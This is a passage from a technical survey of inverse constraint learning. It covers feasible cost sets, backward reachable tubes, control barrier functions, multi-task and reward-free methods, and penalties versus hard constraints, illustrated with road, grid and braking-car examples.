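Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, look for a whole set of cost functions that would make the demonstrator's policy optimal, instead of a single one. They call this the feasible cost set. To find it, they use the advantage of each action, which is the extra reward the demonstrator would get by taking that action once and then returning to the usual policy:

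$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

$Q$ and $V$ are the values of the action and the state under the demonstrator's policy, ignoring the constraint. For a hard constraint, the advantage, $Q - V$, determines which actions have a cost.

| Does the demonstrator ever take the action? | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | zero |
| No | above zero | above zero |
| No | zero or below | zero |

In the earlier example, roads A, B and C have rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and the demonstrator always uses B. Road A has an advantage of 1, so it must have a cost. That cost can be any positive number, because a budget of zero rules out every road with a positive cost. Road C has an advantage of −1, so its cost is zero.

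But the demonstrations don't show that C is allowed. If C were also off limits, the demonstrator would still use B every time. As Papadopoulos and Vouros note, different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, so methods look for the smallest set. Yue and colleagues build this preference into their definition. Preferring the smallest set reduces the risk of forbidding too much, but the learner may then break a rule that the demonstrations couldn't reveal.

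A perfect demonstrator leaves more undetermined than a careless one. A careless driver who was allowed to use C would sometimes take it, so a long run of trips by B is some evidence that C is forbidden. A driver who always picks the best road would never take C even if it were allowed, so never seeing that driver on C is no evidence that it is forbidden.

Another difficulty is how to treat a different route with the same reward as the demonstrator's. Yue and colleagues first say informally that such a route must break the constraint, but their formal condition treats it as permitted. The formal version makes more sense, since on the small grid it leaves open the other eight-step routes through a2 and a3.

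Yue and colleagues propose two ways for the learner to explore when the dynamics are unknown. In the first, the learner goes where its estimates of the cost are least certain. In the second, it considers only policies that might still be the best, meaning those with a high reward and an estimated cost close to the budget. They prove an upper limit on the number of samples that either method needs. The limit grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples the limit.

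One study tested six exploration strategies on four grids, and the second of its own methods learned fastest. But on two of the grids, the overlap between the learned and true constraints levelled off below a perfect match. The missing cells didn't affect the demonstrator's best route. Exploration can show where an action leads, but not whether a rule forbids it, unless breaking the rule has a visible result. The method also assumes that the learner can see what the demonstrator would do in every state the learner visits, but traffic recordings don't show this.

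Evidence about whether C is off limits has to come from a situation in which the driver has a reason to use it. If B closes and the driver stays at home instead of taking C, C is probably off limits.

### Failure and inevitable failure

Suppose the rule is that a car must not hit a wall. The failure set consists of the states in which the car has already hit it. A sensible driver also avoids being 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, because braking could no longer prevent a crash. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and all the states from which the car can no longer avoid it.

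Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, for any reward, avoiding the failure set and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same optimal policies. A policy that never enters the tube never enters the failure set, which is part of the tube. A policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube either, because from there it would be bound to fail. Both rules therefore allow the same policies, so demonstrations from one system can't show which rule the demonstrator had in mind.

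Qadri and colleagues allow for disturbances such as wind. Their tube includes every state from which the worst possible wind would cause a crash, so "bound to fail" here means bound to fail in that wind. In milder wind, a driver could pass through some of these states unharmed. The proof works if there are no disturbances or if the demonstrator always guards against the worst ones, but a driver who accepts a small risk may sometimes enter the tube.

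Their second result is that an ideal learner returns the tube. The learner starts with no constraint and plans for reward plus causal entropy, which gives it some chance of visiting every state. The demonstrator also maximises reward plus entropy, but obeys the rule, and so visits every state outside the tube. A perfect classifier then compares how often each of them visits a state $s$:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}.$$

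The value $\hat c$ is infinite inside the tube, because the demonstrator's frequency there is zero, and finite everywhere else.

This result depends on the assumption that the demonstrator visits every safe state, which rules out cases like road C. Without this assumption, $\hat c$ would also be infinite in every safe state the demonstrator missed. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and point out that demonstrations of several tasks cover more states.

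Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle, using demonstrations for about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. In one version, the car could reverse at up to 0.9 units per second, which was faster than the disturbance could push it. In the other, it could reverse at only 0.1. The more agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, while the other car's tube was larger. The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes computed with a standard numerical solver. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because the caption describes a comparison with the obstacle, not the tube. The researchers suggest that others overlooked the difference because earlier tests often used agile systems, for which the two sets are nearly the same.

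### Using one car's constraint in another

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres for a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and 25 metres for one that brakes at 8 m/s². Both cars have the same failure set, which is hitting the wall. But at that speed, a constraint learned from the first car forbids being within 40 metres of the wall, while one learned from the second forbids only being within 25 metres.

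If the car with better brakes uses the 40-metre constraint, it is safe but slows down 15 metres sooner than necessary. If the car with weaker brakes uses the 25-metre constraint, it can crash. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, it still satisfies the constraint, but even if it brakes as hard as it can from there, it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

This crash happens if the car checks only whether its current state is permitted. A planner with an accurate model of its own car's brakes would predict that braking at 30 metres always leads into forbidden states, so it would start braking at 40 metres. Qadri and colleagues assume a planner of this kind, so their analysis predicts excessive caution rather than crashes. They conclude that a constraint learned from a system agile enough to avoid any failure transfers well, but constraints from less agile systems can make the new system too cautious.

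The same figures could describe one car on dry and wet roads. One argument for learning a constraint instead of copying drivers was that the constraint should still apply when the dynamics change. But a constraint on distance and speed that a learner infers on dry roads doesn't apply on wet ones.

Rewards have a similar problem. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many models of behaviour leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee transfer if the dynamics change even slightly. In the lifting bridge example, where the bridge is up half the time, a reward of −1 when it is down and −9 when it is up leads to the same behaviour as a constant −5. If the bridge is up only 10% of the time, the first reward averages −1.8, which makes the bridge road better than B, while the second is still −5. If the two outcomes were more extreme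 but had the same original average, a much smaller change in the odds would be enough to make the bridge road better.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. For the two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the combined constraint forbids being within 25 metres of the wall, the stopping distance with the better brakes. Adding a car that brakes at 20 m/s² would reduce this to 10 metres, so the constraint approaches the wall itself only if some of the cars have extremely good brakes. The method is also vulnerable to mistakes, because if one learned constraint wrongly permits a state, the combined constraint permits it too.

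They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. "Touching the wall" would be such a feature, unlike position and speed. But somebody has to know which features to supply.

### Control barrier functions

If the car and the road stay the same, it is useful to learn the tube. A safety filter can check each command as it arrives, without planning a whole trip, and replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function. This is a function $B$ that is at least zero in a safe region and that some available command can always keep from falling below zero. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

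$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $f(x)+g(x)u$ is how fast it changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $B$ may fall while it is large, but not once it has reached zero.

For the car with weaker brakes, $B=d-v^2/10$ works as a barrier function, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, $B$ is zero, and full braking keeps it at zero until the car stops. $B=d$ wouldn't work, because a car that is still moving when it reaches the wall can't stop $d$ from falling further. A barrier function therefore has to account for the tube as well as the location of the wall.

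Yang and Sibai apply this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They learn a constraint from demonstrations, use it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural network on these labels as the barrier function. They need to know the dynamics, and they use a reference controller instead of a nominal reward. This controller heads for the goal and ignores safety. The table compares their method with the same training on correct labels.

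| Task | Learned labels: collisions / successes | Correct labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a circle | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The learned labels work nearly as well on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor. Training without a shortcut was slower but reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3%. With two other methods, it crashed at least 65% of the time.

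In the first task, the learned constraint also marked space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated near it. The results also depended heavily on the cutoff between "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 and suggest choosing one by testing on held-out data. This is difficult when nobody can say exactly what counts as failure, as with tailgating, their own example of a rule that is hard to specify.

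### Unable or unwilling?

The tube depends on the driver as well as the car. A driver who takes one second to react at 20 m/s covers another 20 metres before braking, so the car with weaker brakes needs 60 metres to stop. If the learner's model leaves out reaction time, it will infer a 60-metre rule. An automated car that reacts almost instantly would keep 20 metres of extra distance to allow for a delay it doesn't have.

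*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who know what to do but can't do it well with the equipment they have. For example, a person may control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only one axis at a time. The resulting demonstrations are slow and disjointed, even though the arm can move along all its axes at once.

Examples from Li and colleagues show how a constraint learner could go wrong, though they don't infer constraints themselves. In one example, the demonstrator crosses a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right and can move only up, down, left or right. The demonstrator follows the top row and then the right-hand column. The learner can also move diagonally, which would take half as many steps. A constraint learner that assumed the demonstrator could move diagonally too would conclude that diagonal moves,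 or the cells in the middle, are off limits.

Their solution is to learn the goal from the demonstrations and ignore the actions. A network gives each demonstrated state a value of $\delta^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta=0.9$, a state ten steps from the goal has a value of 0.35. The robot's reward for each step is the rise in this value, regardless of which action it took. For states outside the demonstrations, the learner interpolates between the values of states on its own path where its estimates are reliable.

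On a real robot arm, the resulting policy picked up an object in 12 seconds, while behaviour cloning took 100. In a simulated maze, the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's full acceleration. The learner reached the goal in every run, and every action it took was outside the demonstrators' range.

That is a good result if the limit came from the joystick. But Li and colleagues say their simulated limits represent cases in which operators restrict a fast robot for safety and reliability. If the demonstrators in the maze had been obeying a rule about acceleration, their demonstrations would have looked identical, and the same method would have broken the rule at every step. A robot wastes time if it treats an inability as a rule, but it could injure someone if it ignores a real rule.

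Someone who knows the joystick's limits can include them in the learner's model of what the demonstrator could have done, so the slow movements no longer look like a sacrifice. If the limits are unknown, it may help to compare people who use different equipment. A limit that disappears with a better joystick probably came from the joystick, while one that remains may be a rule. This comparison can't identify limits that all the demonstrators share, such as human reaction times.

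### A preference mistaken for a rule

Anwar and colleagues justify fixing the reward by saying that the main task is often easy to write as a simple nominal reward. Travel time is a simple reward, but people may want other things from a trip.

Suppose the driver values the view from road B at 4 points, and the learner knows only about travel time. With $\beta=1$, the driver takes B on 95% of trips and has a 58% chance of taking it ten times in a row. If so, the learner sees the same ten trips as before and forbids A with the same confidence, although A is open. Over more trips, the driver will occasionally take A, which stops a learner that infers hard constraints from forbidding it. But a learner that infers penalties only becomes surer of them with more data, because a 4-point preference for B predicts exactly the same trips as a 4-point penalty on both A and C.

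The learner can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real constraint. Suppose A really is off limits, but the learner's map is out of date and gives A a reward of −5. Forbidding A then multiplies the likelihood of the ten trips by only 2.6, instead of 57,000, because the learner thinks few drivers would choose A even if it were allowed.

Newer methods also depend on the reward. The imagined alternatives that Zhang and colleagues use are evidence of a constraint only if a higher reward means more of what the demonstrator wants, and the researchers list the need for a known reward as a limitation. Yang and Sibai similarly warn that if the demonstrator departs from their reference controller for reasons other than safety, the learner will forbid safe states that the controller would have visited.

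Shah and colleagues come close to measuring how much a wrong reward matters. Their simulated demonstrators all avoided water, but some liked walking on grass and others on rocks. Their method estimates these preferences together with the constraint, and on a 5-by-5 grid it had a mean squared error of 0.027. McPherson and colleagues' method, which takes the reward as given, had an error of 0.25, and Anwar and colleagues' had 0.36.

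The whole difference cannot be attributed to the reward. When Shah and colleagues made their method assume that everyone had the same preferences, its error over 50 sets of demonstrations was 0.0267, only slightly worse than the 0.0233 it had with two groups. Estimating any reward at all may have helped, or the algorithms may differ in other ways. Running one algorithm with several deliberately wrong rewards would separate these explanations. Even with two groups, about 13% of the tiles that their method forbade were open.

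Researchers have studied sensitivity to mistaken assumptions more closely for methods that infer rewards, although the assumptions there are about how people choose, not what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in theory, but in its experiments, across several environments and kinds of human bias, the error in the reward fell steadily as the model came closer to how people really behaved.

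If the same holds for constraints, a better nominal reward should help even if it isn't perfect. Scobee and Sastry's recordings of people crossing an empty floor are one way to estimate that reward. Similarly, recordings of drivers from before anyone restricted road A would show how many already preferred the view from B. For most unwritten rules, though, nobody has recordings from before the rule existed.

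## What do demonstrations of several tasks add?

A cook making a sandwich and a cook clearing the table have different goals, but neither breaks a plate, even though throwing the dishes into the sink would save a little time. If people avoid something in one task, the reason may be specific to that task. A rule is the better explanation if they avoid it in every task, even when doing it would have earned them more reward.

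A second task can settle whether road C is forbidden, which the trips to the town left unclear. Suppose the driver also goes to the railway station, which only B and C reach, with a reward of −3 for B and −1 for C. With $\beta=1$, a driver who may use C takes it on 88% of these trips. If the driver takes C, it is allowed. If the driver instead takes B ten times in a row, forbidding C multiplies the likelihood of those trips by about 1.7 billion. For the ten trips to the town, forbidding C after A had already been forbidden multiplied the likelihood by only 23.

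Demonstrations of other tasks can also show that places the first demonstration missed are allowed. On the small grid, a trip from a3 to a1 would pass through a2, and a trip from e3 to e1 would pass through e2. After those two trips, the only cells that no demonstration has entered are c1 and c2, which are both out of bounds.

### Better routes have to break the rule

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* introduced the problem of learning one constraint from several tasks. Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the reward for each task. For each demonstration, the learner looks for trajectories with the same start and goal that obey the dynamics and would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator earned the most reward the constraint allowed, each of these trajectories must violate the constraint somewhere.

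The learner finds these trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one trajectory in the set, changes it by a random amount in a random direction without leaving the set, and repeats. With enough repetitions, the samples cover the whole set evenly.

The learner then divides the space into cells and looks for a value of $O(z)$ for each cell $z$, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted, such that

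$$\sum_{z\in\xi}O(z)=0\ \text{ for every demonstration }\xi,\qquad \sum_{z\in\xi'}O(z)\ge 1\ \text{ for every better trajectory }\xi'.$$

This is an integer program, a standard kind of problem that existing software can solve. The trajectories can come from any number of tasks, because every trajectory restricts the same list of cells.

A better trajectory is much more informative if most of its cells are already known to be safe. If it crosses five unknown cells, any of them could be forbidden, so it rules out only one in 32 of the possible constraints, compared with half if it crosses just one. The learner therefore also changes short stretches of a demonstration and leaves the rest alone. On the small grid, the direct route along the bottom row differs from the demonstration only at c1, so c1 must be forbidden.

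To find the cells it can be sure are forbidden, the learner marks each cell in turn as permitted and reruns the solver. If no solution remains, every constraint that fits the evidence forbids that cell. Chou and colleagues prove that, for systems that move in discrete time steps, the states identified this way are forbidden as long as the forbidden region is at least as thick as the distance the system can move in one step. With continuous motion and coarsely spaced time points, the identified region can extend a limited distance past the true boundary. Apart from that, the method errs by leaving forbidden places open, the opposite of being over-conservative.

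A test of this idea used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region and four demonstrations, each with its own start and goal. Before any demonstrations, about 34 million constraints were possible. The table shows how many remained.

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated cells | Using better routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
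| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three constraints differ in only two cells. No start and goal give a better route that enters just one of those cells, so more tasks of the same kind could never show which is forbidden.

The learner can be sure that a state is forbidden only if it knows that every other state on the trajectory is safe. The trajectory must therefore enter the forbidden region and leave it within two steps. If the agent moves at most one metre per step, the learner can be certain only about the outermost metre of the region. When the reward depends on distance alone, no path is shorter than a straight demonstration, so the learner can infer nothing from it about what lies on either side.

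Chou and colleagues fill in the rest by preferring smooth regions. This version has no guarantee, but in one test it recovered a U-shaped region exactly. They also recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. Because people don't drive optimally, the learner treated a trajectory as certain to be a violation only if it reduced the quantity the task minimises by at least 10% compared with the person's trajectory. For smaller reductions, it lowered the probability in proportion. The error was higher in this experiment than in any of their others.

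Like other grid-based methods, this one scales poorly to many variables. Zhang and colleagues' method of imagined alternatives uses the same reasoning without a grid, and the learner has to estimate the dynamics.

### A game between one constraint and many policies

Kim and colleagues replace the search over trajectories with repeated planning. They describe this as a game with two players. The policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The constraint player picks the constraint that best separates the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. With $K$ tasks, the game is

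$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\,r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

Here $J(\pi,r-\lambda c)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ minus $\lambda$ times its expected cost. Each task has its own reward $r^k$, demonstrator $\pi_E^k$, learner's policy $\pi^k$ and multiplier $\lambda^k$, but all tasks share the constraint $c$.

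With one task, this is the loop described at the start. When the loop ends, the learner keeps the constraint that does best on demonstrations it set aside.

With demonstrations of only one task, inverse constraint learning tends to forbid every state the demonstrator didn't visit, because planners often include some randomness that could take the learner to any of those states.

The multi-task version makes three changes:

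- Before the first round, it discards every candidate constraint under which any of the $K$ demonstrators has a positive expected cost.
- In each round, it solves $K$ planning problems, each with a budget of zero.
- It then chooses the next constraint using the policies and demonstrations from all the tasks together.

Suppose the person making sandwiches never goes near the sink. A learner trained only on those demonstrations might infer that the sink is off-limits. But the person clearing the table goes there constantly, so a learner trained on both tasks discards that constraint.

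For a single task, one of the learned constraints is guaranteed to yield a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator's and is about as safe. It earns at least as much because the learner picks the highest-reward policy within the budget, and the demonstrator's policy always fits within that budget.

The part about safety uses regret, a standard measure in the theory of repeated games. Regret here is how much worse the constraint player's choices were than the best single constraint in hindsight. If the average regret per step is $\bar\epsilon$, at least one policy has a true cost that exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$ over $T$ steps. With 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.002, the excess is at most 2. Standard algorithms for choosing the constraint bring the average regret towards zero over more rounds.

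This proof doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal. If the demonstrator is safe but slow, the learner may earn more reward than the demonstrator. In the same case, Chou and colleagues' method would require knowing how slow the demonstrator was.

### When do the tasks reveal the rule itself?

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for finding the true constraint, which is harder than matching the demonstrator on known tasks. They describe each policy by a list of numbers that records how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the policies that use up the budget exactly lie on a flat surface, with the safe policies on one side. Enough points on that surface determine its position, which gives the cost of every action, apart from the overall scale.

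The method needs as many optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. The small grid has 15 cells and four moves, so it would need 60. No demonstrator may be a mixture of the others, and each must be able to get more reward if the rule were removed. Each must also take every possible action at least occasionally. People who obey a hard constraint, such as a cook who never breaks a plate, don't meet this last requirement, so the result applies to limits on average cost but not to hard constraints.

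Kim and colleagues conclude that a robot needs the constraint to be right only where its tasks give it a reason to go, so recovering the whole constraint is usually the wrong goal.

Their second condition is statistical. They assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, and that the learner chooses from a finite list of constraints. A constraint that no demonstrator broke in many tasks will then rarely forbid what a demonstrator would do in a new one. By the inequality in their proof, if the list has 1,000 constraints, 530 tasks are enough to be 95% sure that each constraint the demonstrators obeyed would permit the demonstrator's behaviour in at least 90% of new tasks. A list of a million constraints would need 875 tasks. Raising the 90% to 95% would take four times as many tasks.

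Under the full theorem, the learner earns at most $2\epsilon T$ less reward than the demonstrator and has at most $(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)T$ more true cost, on average over new tasks. Here $T$ is the number of steps in a run and $\epsilon$ is the error from having seen only some of the tasks. If rewards and costs are between −1 and 1 per step, then with $T=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ the learner could lose 200 points of reward and have 300 units of extra cost, even if $\bar\epsilon$ is zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for certifying a particular robot. Because the bound is an average, a robot could also satisfy it and still do something very unsafe in a rare task.

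### Walls in a maze

Kim and colleagues' first tests used a single task, in which the legged robot Ant earned reward for moving to the right. In one version it had to stay below a speed of 0.75, and in the other, on one side of a line. The demonstrators were policies trained with the true constraint. The researchers gave the learner the relevant variable and the constraint's linear form, so it only had to find the right numbers.

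After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. The learner's policies earned more reward than the demonstrators' under both limits. Their true cost was lower than the demonstrators' with the position limit and slightly higher with the speed limit. When the researchers added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the learner no longer found the exact limits, but its policies were still about as safe as the demonstrators' and earned more reward. The researchers ran each test only three times.

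They also report that Chou and colleagues' method did much worse, with errors of 0.25 and 0.31. But hit-and-run sampling couldn't cover runs of more than 1,000 steps with about 30 state variables, so they replaced both the sampler and the solver. The version they tested was their own constraint-learning step, applied once to a different set of trajectories. The comparison is therefore evidence for repeating the loop, but provides little evidence of how the original method would do on problems small enough for it to handle.

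The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals in the right-hand column, each with two possible starting points on the left. The Ant robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one had a cost of 1. A route planner and trained controllers handled the movement, so the learner mainly had to find the walls.

From demonstrations of only one goal, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. When it had demonstrations of all ten goals, its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after a single round. Over further rounds it recovered approximately the whole maze, without access to the real one during training.

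Kim and colleagues also learned a separate constraint from each task and tried combining the ten, both by averaging them and by taking the highest value for each cell, but neither method worked. Suppose only one task uses a certain corridor. The constraint from that task leaves the corridor open, but the other nine may mark it as a wall because their demonstrators never went there. The average then favours a wall by nine to one, and taking the highest value closes the corridor if even one constraint is mistaken. Forbidding only what all ten constraints forbid would keep the corridor open but could lose real walls. Training on all the data together avoids the problem because a visit in one task counts as evidence for every task.

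The researchers scored the policies on the same ten goals, so this test supports the argument about false walls more directly than it supports the theorem about new tasks. The maze also couldn't show which kind of constraint the game finds when an agent can't stop or turn in time. Qadri and colleagues proved that the ideal answer in that case is the backward reachable tube. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later used the multi-task method to label states as safe or unsafe.

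### Doing without the rewards

Both methods need to know the reward for every task, and a wrong reward can make an ordinary preference look like a rule. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by learning only from what the demonstrators did, not from what they passed up.

The method describes each policy by its expected totals on a list of features. Suppose one driver spends 6 seconds per trip above the speed limit and never follows closely, while another never speeds but spends 4 seconds per trip close behind another car, and both obey the rules. A driver who behaves like the first on half of all trips and like the second on the other half averages 3 seconds of speeding and 2 seconds of close following per trip. If every rule is a limit on a weighted sum of the features, this mixture must be safe too, because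 its weighted sum is the average of two sums that are within the limit.

The learner therefore allows exactly the policies whose features are a mixture of the demonstrators':

$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i}w_i f(\pi_i),\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}.$$

Here $f(\pi)$ is the list of feature totals and each $w_i$ is one demonstrator's share. $S$ is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Its flat sides are the learned constraints, and the learner can plan within them for any new reward.

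A driver who spends 6 seconds speeding and 4 seconds following closely is outside this set, since the true rule might limit the total time spent on the two. A driver who does neither is also outside it. A person would see that this is harmless, but the learner has no information about which features are bad, so it can't rule out a rule that requires a minimum amount of them.

Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what the demonstrators did, so it might do extremely badly on a new task. This is true if the features record how often a policy takes each action in each state, because a learner that matches a mixture of those totals is replaying a mixture of the demonstrated policies. On Lindner and colleagues' 10-by-10 grids, an imitator that chose the best demonstrated policy performed exactly as well as their method, even with new goals. Their method did better only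 when the dynamics changed, when it stayed safe while the imitator became unsafe.

With coarser features, many policies can have the same totals, including policies that nobody demonstrated. In a driving simulator, the learner saw cars turn left and right at a junction, and its task was then to drive straight on. Its policies stayed within the true constraints, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned a high reward. The imitator did much worse because it had no demonstration of going straight. The success depends on someone choosing suitable features, and on a fallback for when the planner finds no policy inside the permitted set. When that happened, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

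Lindner and colleagues can also reply that some caution is unavoidable. They prove that for any policy outside $S$, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator acted optimally but the policy breaks a constraint. So a learner that doesn't know the rewards can't allow more policies and still be certain of safety. Kim and colleagues' learner can allow more because it has extra information, but it loses that advantage if the information is wrong.

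The set $S$ also grows as demonstrations accumulate. If the demonstrators are optimal, the rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution, the learner eventually does as well as someone who knows the constraint. A similar result holds for demonstrators who make mistakes at random. But the guarantee can require a very large number of demonstrations, because the learner may have to see every corner of the true safe set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features. For a set with 100,000 corners and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for optimal demonstrators gives about 29 million demonstrations.

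Lindner and colleagues also prove that there may be no shared penalty that reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour when added to every task's reward. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own $\lambda$.

### Separating the task from the rule

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, take a position between these two. Their learner doesn't know the task's reward, but it knows which features the reward depends on. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a single reward $r$ that explains everything the demonstrator did, then splits it into two parts:

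$$r=r_p+r_c.$$

The task part, $r_p$, may use only the task features. The learner chooses the $r_p$ whose policy is closest in KL divergence to the policy for the full reward. The rest of the reward is $r_c$, and the cost is $-r_c$. For a new task, the learner replaces $r_p$ and keeps the cost. The cost limit is the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations, so one bad step would loosen the limit for every later task.

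In the main example, a robot carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task features are the positions of the tray and the goal. These can explain why the tray moves towards the goal, but not why it moves carefully, so $r_c$ accounts for the care.

Jang and colleagues trained their learner on 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. Its success rate reached 89.1%. With new objects, the rate was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues. In a separate test, the constraints learned by the other methods correlated strongly with the task's reward, while those learned by Jang and colleagues' method had almost no correlation with it. This suggests that the other methods had mixed part of the old task into the rule. Jang and colleagues also ran their method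 on a real robot arm, which learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object.

Each constraint was learned from demonstrations of one skill, and only the tests varied. Without demonstrations of a second task, the learner relies on the choice of features to separate the rule from the task, and a poor choice can cause errors in either direction. If the demonstrator simply liked to move smoothly, the tray and goal positions couldn't express that preference, so the learner would treat smoothness as part of the rule. If the rule was to keep the tray away from the edge of the table, the tray's position could express it, so the learner might count the rule as part of the task and discard it when the task changed.

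### One rule for every task

Variety helps only if it takes demonstrators to different places or gives them different reasons to break the rule. Shah and colleagues' demonstrators preferred different terrain, but in a 6-by-6 grid example they all walked from the same corner to the opposite one. The learner correctly forbade the water but also forbade several dry tiles that neither kind of walker had visited. A few walkers with other destinations might have shown that those tiles were allowed.

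*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that most methods use whatever demonstrations they get, which may not be informative about the constraint. It proposes choosing demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the road example, a learner unsure about C would ask the driver to go to the station instead of watching ten more trips to the town.

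All the methods for combining tasks assume that the same constraint applies in every task. Suppose nine tasks are ordinary trips, and in the tenth an ambulance driver goes through a red light. Kim and colleagues' learner discards every constraint that any demonstrator broke, so it drops the rule about red lights for all ten tasks. Chou and colleagues' learner would mark crossing on red as safe, and Lindner and colleagues' would let an ordinary trip include some ambulance driving. Adding tasks removes wrongly inferred constraints, but it also makes it more likely that one of the tasks contains a justified exception. A learner can represent such an exception only if its constraint can differ between situations.

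## Would a penalty in the reward do as well as a constraint?

Many of the algorithms described so far plan with the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$, adjusting $\lambda$ until the policy stays within its budget. If the final policy maximises a penalised reward, the learner could skip the constraint and learn that reward directly by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Scobee and Sastry argue that a rule such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural to write as a hard constraint than as a penalty. But a penalty could lead to the same driving.

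### A penalty for one task

If a policy stays within the budget, then $\epsilon-J(\pi,c)$ is at least zero, so adding $\lambda$ times this amount can't lower the policy's score:

$$J(\pi,r)\ \le\ J(\pi,r)+\lambda\big(\epsilon-J(\pi,c)\big)\ =\ J(\pi,r-\lambda c)+\lambda\epsilon .$$

For any $\lambda\ge 0$, the maximum of the right-hand side over all policies is therefore an upper limit on what a rule-abiding policy can earn. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the lowest of these limits equals the reward of the best rule-abiding policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly below the budget. The best rule-abiding policy also maximises $r-\lambda^* c$, where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier that gives the lowest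 limit.

This works because a driver can mix policies. Choosing at random between a policy with high cost and high reward and one with low cost and low reward can give any weighted average of the two. The best achievable reward therefore rises with the budget along a concave curve. The slope of that curve is $\lambda^*$, the reward that one more unit of budget would add.

The driver may use road A on one trip in ten and uses road B otherwise. The rewards are −2 for A and −3 for B, and only A has a cost, 1 per trip. Raising the budget by 0.1 would raise the average reward by 0.1, so $\lambda^*=1$. With this penalty, A and B are both worth −3, so using A on one trip in ten is one of the best policies.

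But using A on every trip is equally good at that penalty, and it has ten times the permitted cost. A slightly smaller penalty makes "always A" the only best policy, and a slightly larger one makes "never A" the only best policy, so no penalty makes using A on one trip in ten the only best policy.

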